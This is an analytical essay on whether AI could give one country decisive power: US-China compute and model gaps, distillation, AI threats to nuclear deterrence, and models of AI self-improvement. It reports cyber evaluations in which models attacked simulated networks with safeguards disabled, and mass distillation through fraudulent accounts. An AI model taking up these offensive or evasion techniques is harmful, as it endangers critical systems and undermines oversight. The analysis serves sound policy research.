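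Suppose one economy is twice the size of another, and the larger starts out growing at 10% a year and the smaller at 5%. The larger economy will be three times the size of the smaller after five years, six times after eight and eleven times after nine. In the tenth year the equation makes the larger economy's output infinite, so some physical limit has to slow its growth before then. The argument needs machines that can do nearly all human work, but they need not do AI research. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth this much.

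Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if all other countries traded freely among themselves, together they would grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%, close to the 70% he suggests. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

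No country makes everything it needs, so suddenly breaking off trade would reduce output. In Davidson's illustration, every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. But if output were doubling every year or faster, the leader would recover quickly, and it could threaten to break off trade to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

Davidson takes the spread of technology much more seriously as an objection. American AI companies would have good reason to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American system might show workers at a German plant how to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. Stopping such sales would take a large, coordinated government effort against the companies' wishes. Davidson considers such an effort most likely if the United States and its allies acted together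 to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power in the United States. He is unsure whether it would work.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is more confident, and argues that once AI systems do all the sensitive work, no human employee will know the secrets and no human spy will be able to join the project. The commenter thinks even a small country with a big enough head start in an intelligence explosion could then outgrow everyone else, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis. But even if a country outgrew its rivals peacefully and broke no rules, they would still face a future in which it could take whatever it liked.

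Its allies would also have reason to worry. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. This is another commitment problem, although Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together. He adds that a temporary leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

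### How large the lead in chips is

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to calculate how much electricity the computers could use, and estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings were likely to hold. Their central estimate is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and the range is 3% to 12% if only the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate is counted. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site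 will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

The 7% figure compares two sites and is a poor guide to the two countries' totals. Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese sites that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they import, smuggle or rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for the whole country, including smuggled chips and rented Western ones. It also reaches 2.8 million by a separate, rougher method that starts from the work Chinese AI systems do. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts American cloud companies' holdings at about 16 million, roughly six times China's total.

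Other measures of the gap give very different answers:

| Measure | American lead | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One of China's largest AI sites against the world's largest (Cottier and Bye) | 14 times | All other sites |
| Computing power that Nvidia and Huawei produce (Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*) | 25 times | Other chipmakers, and the chips China imports |
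| AI chips held by American cloud companies against all those available to China (ChinaTalk and the cloud estimate) | 6 times | American chips outside the big cloud companies |
| Electrical capacity of all data centres (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*) | 2.3 times | How good the chips are, and how many of them run AI |

In a long confrontation, a country's total computing power matters more than the size of its largest site, because it can run copies of a model wherever it has chips. But nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the figure between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. At the upper end, Chinese companies would be using more than half of the providers' chips. In a crisis, the United States could order the providers to cut off that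 access overnight.

The lead in chip production will probably last several years. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to ease the shortage by 2028, but also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

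Forecasts for the years after 2030 are much less certain. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in that period, because it may have learned to make the most advanced chip-printing machines and because American data centres will face electricity shortages that Chinese ones will not. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) also describes China's enormous investment in electricity as a way to narrow the gap. If American leaders came to expect China to overtake them, they would be the ones with a motive for preventive conflict.

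### How far behind the models are

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the difference in chips would suggest. If computing power grows about two and a half times a year, as it has for the leading supercomputers, a sixfold gap equals nearly two years of growth. Yet Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, and never more than 14. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has put the lag of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at four months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports the same figure from Mozilla. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

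Part of this disagreement comes from how analysts convert test scores into months. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on Epoch AI's index of model capability. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so eight points would normally take about seven months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at irregular intervals and that few models have exactly the same score. The lag therefore depends on whether analysts compare a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend.

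Comparisons of American and Chinese models also cover only released models, so the measured gap would not change if an American company kept a much stronger model to itself. Among released models, the gap can look trivial. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the best Chinese model only 2.7% behind the best American one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In July, DW reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tests with far less computing power.

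### How followers catch up

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capability into what it produces with its own chips, researchers and data, and what it takes from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer asks the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can thus acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the costly work that produced them.

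In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) also describes allegations that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If that is true, Kimi K3's strong results are weaker evidence of what China could do alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation among the ways China draws on American AI because they think it may well have a significant influence and could be curbed.

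A Reuters review republished by MyJoyOnline found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army also widely use distillation for military work, building small, specialised models that run on their own equipment. According to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, this does not require the advanced chips that American export controls are meant to keep from China.

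Published research spreads the methods for building AI. Davidson's example is o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing that o1 did better when it used more computing power to think, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. A rival that stole a finished model would have one as good as the leader's, but would still have to run it on its own chips. With a sixth of the leader's chips, the rival could run only a sixth as many copies.

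A follower that relies on distillation can stay close only while it has access to the leader's best models. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore want to know how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. If most of China's progress comes from American models, Chinese progress would slow as well. But if American developers kept advancing and stopped releasing their best models, China would have to advance on its own, and a gap of a few months could widen quickly. The balance of power could then shift abruptly without either country's stock of chips growing faster than before.

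### A shift that takes five or ten years

Without such a cut-off, a lead built on chips would probably grow over years. Rivals could watch the factories and data centres going up, so they would have less reason to fear a surprise. They would also find the shift harder to undo, because building an advanced chip industry takes many years, while copying a method they have learned about may take only weeks.

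Whether such a shift rules out a peaceful settlement depends on how much the declining state's military position would weaken. In the earlier example, that state has a 60% chance of winning today, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is at stake by fighting. If its chance of winning falls at a steady rate, no bargain can keep the peace when its final chance is below the figure shown here.

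| Discount factor (δ) | Decline over 5 years | Decline over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5% | no decline is large enough |
| 0.95 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.98 | 35% | 29% |

At a discount factor of 0.95, a ten-year shift is dangerous only if it leaves the declining state almost certain to lose, so a sixfold lead in chips would have to produce something close to a decisive strategic advantage. Over five years, a much smaller drop in the state's chances of winning would be enough. The extra five years matter little to a very patient government, because it would refuse to let its chances fall from 60% to 29% even over a decade.

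The leading country can also reduce the shift in power by selling computing power to its rival. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which opposes such sales, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Such a sale would resemble the compensation that earlier diplomats offered to rivals, and it would be more credible than a promise of restraint because the United States could not take the chips back. But chips become outdated within a few years, so the United States would have to keep selling newer ones to maintain the balance, and China would have to rely on an American promise to do so.

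## The case that nuclear weapons and slow adoption limit the shift

A lead in AI creates a commitment problem only if the leading state could one day use it to win a war with bearable losses. That might never be possible if its rival could still destroy several of its cities. James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, makes this argument about AI in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He concludes that AGI, a term he uses loosely for anything from today's models to superintelligence, is unlikely to help a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed one.

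Fearon has not retracted his theory, but he doubts that AI would produce a large and rapid power shift between nuclear powers. He therefore sees little reason for an all-out AI race or an attack on a rival's programme.

### Why economic size stops deciding security

Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do great harm to the enemy's population. A state's safety depended on its soldiers, tanks and aircraft, and therefore on the size of its economy. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a weak state can deter a much stronger one if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back.

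Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half the population of South Korea and 7% of that of the United States. Such a country would be almost helpless against a determined great power if it had neither nuclear weapons nor another great power's protection. Its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and the United States has been unable to make it stop developing more, despite having thousands more warheads. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani use the same example. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Winter-Levy put the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over the North at a thousand to one.

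That comparison weakens the economic argument for dominance. Even if AI made one economy ten times as large as its rival's, the gap would be a hundredth of the one North Korea already faces. But nuclear weapons are not North Korea's only deterrent, because Seoul is close enough to the border for the North to devastate it with conventional missiles. North Korea has also protected little beyond its territory and regime. China or the United States in relative decline would have much more to lose, including allies, markets and influence over other countries.

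Nuclear weapons also change how states settle disputes. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the result depends at least as much on how strongly each side cares about the dispute as on which side has the stronger military. Better AI could strengthen a state's military, but it would not make its government care more about a dispute such as the one over Taiwan.

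### Destroying a rival's weapons

To escape this situation, a state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

A disarming first strike would have to hit every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and buried store of warheads at almost the same time. Fearon expects such an operation to involve thousands of uncertain steps, and no government could rehearse it against the real target. Air traffic control is also complicated, but it runs every day, so engineers can find and fix its faults. If a strike needed 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37%. An attacker could improve the odds by aiming several weapons at each target, but extra weapons would not help if the plan rested on a mistake, such as taking decoys for real launchers.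 Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

Submarines are the hardest targets because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy describes how AI might find them by combining sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of faint wakes, while underwater drones patrolled the sea. But one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy them all. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well, but never well enough to disarm the Soviet Union. It succeeded partly because the submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

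AI looks more promising against the lorries that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. A model that sorted through them could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But the defender has cheap countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, dummy vehicles and launchers that drive faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

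Fearon adds that commanders can randomise their decisions. If a commander makes a choice by privately flipping a coin, AI cannot predict it because it lacks the detailed information that determines how the coin will land. He also relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, the great powers could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

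An attacker would also need sensor fusion, which combines readings from many sensors into one picture of where everything is. In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that more data and faster computers will not make that picture reliable enough. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains his two reasons. First, sensors fail and enemies plant false signals, so an analyst needs a theory about which readings to ignore, and more readings of equally doubtful quality cannot supply one. The second reason is computational complexity, or how fast a calculation grows with the size of the problem. For example, if each of 30 vehicles might be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a billion possible combinations, and each additional vehicle doubles that number. A clever method can skip most of them, but Geist argues that the hardest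 problems would still take far longer to solve than a strike allows.

Lin admires the book but points out that this result applies to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less computation than an exact one. That helps a commander who wants a useful picture of a battlefield more than one who must find every launcher. A defender can also make the problem harder with decoys and jamming, which it can test against its own forces. It knows those forces far better than the attacker does, and Geist thinks AI would be most useful for this kind of defence.

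### Blocking the order to retaliate

An attacker might also try to block the order to retaliate. Fearon suggests further isolating nuclear systems, which states already keep largely separate from outside networks, and protecting radio messages with random codes printed on paper. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

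Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. The American command network alone consists of more than 150 systems. Even destroying a country's leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain orders to launch a nuclear strike if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically in similar circumstances.

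AI's hacking ability has grown very quickly. According to the British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards switched off. In April, the institute had reported the first successful attack by any model on its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months.

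The test provides little evidence about whether AI could disable nuclear command systems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An attack on nuclear command would also have to disable many separate systems at once, some of them isolated from other networks and some not digital. The attacker could not try its methods on the real systems without risking discovery, and the other side might mistake the attempt for the start of a nuclear war. The result is better evidence of what AI could do to the more ordinary networks that conventional forces and their suppliers use.

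### Stopping the missiles

A missile defence for the United States would have less than half an hour to track hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the right ones. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help predict trajectories and recognise decoys, but rivals could disguise their missile tests to mislead it.

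Even a perfect missile defence would stop only missiles. Fearon points out that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or send them to the rival's ports in underwater drones. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Ukraine showed that a state can smuggle weapons deep into a hostile country when it hid drones in Russia and used them to attack airfields.

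The main reply to this case is that AI could make the attacker's task affordable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that nuclear forces have been protected so far because countering them is too expensive, not because physics rules it out. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always overwhelm the defence. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading country could then buy radar satellites to spot submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival would still pay the old price for each new silo.

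His own figures suggest that this would be difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending, so eliminating both would make their products two to three times cheaper. A tenfold saving would also require removing most of the cost of production, which includes welding, assembly and bought-in parts. Pimpale answers that engineering and testing make many parts expensive too. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. But a tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor's price down to that of the missile. In his example of a cost-effective defence, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredth of its original price.

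Winter-Levy accepts that AI might still find a method nobody has thought of. Fearon objects to reasoning from this possibility because, if AGI might do anything that physics allows, there is no limit to the threats one can imagine, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. He concedes that nuclear deterrence would fail if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems. He makes a strong case against every method anyone has described, but people who expect a decisive strategic advantage often have in mind inventions nobody can describe yet.

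### What nuclear weapons do to the bargain

In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons make war more costly and make its outcome depend less on AI. As before, an overnight shift rules out a bargain if the declining state's chance of winning falls by more than the combined cost of war, but the two costs may now differ. Write D for what the declining state would lose by fighting today, and R for what the rising state would lose by fighting after the shift. If the declining state's chance falls from p to p′, no peaceful bargain exists if

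p − p′ > D + R.

In an overnight fall from 0.6 to zero, with each side losing 0.1 from conventional fighting, no bargain exists without nuclear weapons, because the fall of 0.6 is larger than the combined loss of 0.2. If the declining state might retaliate with nuclear weapons, R rises by the chance of retaliation multiplied by the damage it would do. Once this adds 0.4 to R, a bargain becomes possible. A bargain is therefore impossible only if the rising state is more certain of avoiding retaliation than the table shows.

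| Damage from retaliation, as a multiple of everything at stake | Certainty of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 98% |

If losing several cities would be ten times as bad as losing everything in dispute, a first strike would be worth launching only if AI made it more than 96% certain to succeed. To be that sure of sinking ten submarines, the attacker would need a 99.6% chance of sinking each one.

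The table treats all retaliation as equally bad, but American policy has long assumed otherwise. Supporters of that policy think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so even an imperfect first strike is valuable. Rodriguez finds this fairly persuasive, and gives the example of a strike that destroys 295 of a rival's 300 weapons. If AI reduced the expected damage from ten times the stakes to twice, 80% certainty would be enough to rule out a bargain. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists reject the supporters' view, because if a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, it would still devastate the United States.

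Nuclear weapons protect the rising state as well. If attacking it today carried a serious risk of nuclear war, D would rise, and once D reached 0.6 the declining state would have nothing to gain from war. Covert sabotage would keep D low, but it would only delay the shift.

The auction Fearon describes also makes the power shift smaller. Suppose resolve, which AI leaves unchanged, counts for half of the outcome. AI progress that would otherwise have cut the declining state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.1 would then cut it only to 0.35. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95, no bargain exists when this smaller fall takes less than about two years, compared with nine years for the larger fall. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.125 or more, a bargain exists however fast the smaller fall happens.

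These calculations depend on what governments believe, and a government may fear a first strike that is impossible, a danger Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. The state could respond by moving its launchers faster, which causes more accidents, or by letting lower-ranking officers order a launch, in case an enemy cuts its communications, which makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

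### Wars that stay conventional

Nuclear weapons are less effective at protecting a country's less important interests. Fearon grants that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If neither side would risk its cities over such territory, a war might stay conventional and do relatively little damage, and the commitment problem could return on a smaller scale.

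Taiwan is the most serious case. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an invasion. He also lists Taiwan among the disputes that states might care about enough to risk nuclear war, so nobody could count on the fighting to stay conventional. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors can find them and more accurate weapons can hit them.

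Cyberattacks could make war more or less likely. Fearon thinks they might slightly discourage it if both sides suspect that the other has penetrated their systems, because neither could be confident that a complicated operation would work. But if one side could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications, its conventional forces would gain a great advantage, at least for a while. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic, though the British test makes the offensive part easier to imagine.

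### From a capability to a working force

Armed forces may change much more slowly than AI does. Fearon points out that even if AGI worked out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small questions about design and production, and train military units to use the drones. People in different parts of an organisation want different things and keep information to themselves, and more intelligent AI does not remove those conflicts. He suspects that the greatest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry most efficient, and that success at this will depend more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

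Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that Chinese AI projects could enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that to build and use drones, a country needs minerals, components, energy, engineers and organised military units as well as a model with high test scores. One country might have the best model while another uses AI in more of its factories, and a lead in models might disappear with the next release.

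Slow adoption gives followers time to catch up. If armed forces needed five years to turn a new model into working weapons, a rival seven months behind in AI would have an equally good model for almost four and a half of those years. The country that adopted the technology faster might then gain more than the one that developed it first. Slow adoption also spreads out the power shift, which makes a peaceful settlement easier to reach.

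Defenders can be slow to adapt as well. Fearon accepts that time lags could matter, since a defender needs time to protect its forces or adopt the same AI. Winter-Levy describes a race between how fast AI progress produces a military advantage and how fast threatened states respond. If they respond too slowly, they are vulnerable for a time, and a fast takeoff makes this more likely. He still expects politics and bureaucracy to slow the leader down, because its armed forces would have to test the technology and rewrite their plans, and would take particular care where a mistake could mean nuclear war.

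Militaries would adopt AI fastest where it needs no new hardware. They could use a model to search existing satellite images for missile launchers without building a new factory or satellite, and Winter-Levy warns that rivals might not know about the breakthrough. Rivals would notice thousands of underwater sensors or a vast new missile defence while the leader was still building them, and could begin to respond.

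## How fast AI could improve itself

A six-month lead becomes five years of progress at the old pace only if AI research becomes ten times faster and the leader gets that speedup first. Whether automation would speed up research that much depends on how the gains from self-improvement compare with the growing difficulty of finding good ideas as researchers use up the easy ones.

### The growth model

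Economists weigh these effects with a standard equation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is software quality and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work in parallel, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

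Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Researchers usually compare the two exponents as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if r is below one.

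For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If r is 2, cumulative effort has to rise by only 41% for efficiency to double again. With twice as many AI researchers, the second doubling takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for each doubling, so the second takes two years and the third takes four, even though the workforce keeps growing.

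Better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. The table uses this as the length of the first doubling and keeps λ at 1.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold improvement | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | about 380 years | 1,000 times slower |
| 0.8 | 119% | 9.2 years | 6 times slower |
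| 1 | 100% | 3.8 years | the same |
| 1.2 | 89% | 2.4 years | 3 times faster |
| 1.5 | 79% | 1.6 years | 10 times faster |
| 2 | 71% | 1.2 years | 32 times faster |

Progress could still surge if r is slightly below one, because the pace may jump when AI first takes over the research. If the pace jumped eightfold and r were 0.8, a thousandfold improvement would take about 14 months instead of nine years, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

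Chan and colleagues' estimate suggests that AI could greatly expand the research workforce. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day. The chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

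### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns, so progress might accelerate without more chips.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then simulated how far the acceleration might go under different assumptions about the initial jump in pace, the value of r, the losses when many researchers work in parallel, and how far software can improve. Their central value for r is about 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They think there is about a 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.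 The two papers draw heavily on the same historical estimates, so the second is not independent evidence for the first.

Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, use newer figures from an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The essay's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. The 90% interval includes values below one in two of those areas, and the widest interval is 0.4 to 2.7.

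Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and the progress made in a year at today's pace then takes five weeks. This calculation leaves out any initial jump, which would mean progress reaches that speed sooner.

A λ of 1.4 is generous, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, even though large teams usually duplicate some of their work. With the same r but a λ of 1, progress reaches the tenfold pace after 23 months, and with a λ of 0.6 it takes just over three years. The equation also stops being usable soon after the tenfold pace is reached. With Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace becomes infinite after 19 months, so physical limits must slow progress before then.

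The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period they cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. That would make the estimates too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, so they miss work in neighbouring fields.

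The same calculation shows how the acceleration would widen a lead. Suppose a follower has the same chips as the leader and is seven months behind, the average Chinese lag since 2023. When the leader reaches ten times the old pace, the follower has reached only about twice the old pace, and the gap between them equals a little over two years of progress at the old pace. The gap is smaller than the almost six years given by multiplying seven months by ten, because the leader has only just reached the tenfold pace.

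### Whether experiments would set the pace

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas about AI. If 20 million automated researchers shared the chips that a few thousand people use now, most of them might be unable to run experiments.

How serious this is depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, extra researchers can keep making up for a fixed supply of computing power, for instance by designing smaller tests or choosing them better. If it is below one, research output reaches a ceiling however many researchers there are. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed.

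| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per researcher, that would suggest one can replace the other. On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58.

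Their other specification accounts for the growing size of the best models. A test on a small model may reveal little about one a thousand times larger, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the latest model. The cost of an experiment that size rose faster than wages. This specification gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

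The data are not good enough to show which specification is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. This implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

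Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and could continue to. But a company can use the same savings to train a more capable model, and full-size experiments on that model would need as much computing power as before. The speed of AI self-improvement therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small models already works for some purposes, and better AI researchers might extend it to others.

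Many improvements also help large models more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms for the initial stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the paper's extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once they get too far ahead of the available hardware, and progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

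OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that computing power is already scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that after the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models, so they evidently already had other uses for it.

If experiments limit the pace of AI research, the takeoff would be slower, and the American lead of roughly six to one in chips would become a lead in research speed. If labour can replace experiments, a country with far fewer chips could start its own intelligence explosion.

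Training time could also slow AI's self-improvement. A major training run can take three months or more, so the 17-month acceleration in Chan and colleagues' example leaves time for only five or six in a row. Companies can improve a model between runs, but nobody knows by how much.

AI also has to take over the tasks that only people can do now. If people still had to do 5% of the work at the old speed, research could never become more than 20 times faster, even if AI did everything else instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating gains in software efficiency, which supply more AI labour, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that people must do. If the tasks depend on one another, running more copies of an AI cannot make up for the tasks it is unable to do.

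### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop where some experts saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Figures that AI companies have released since then make that view harder to hold, though most of these figures measure activity more than progress.

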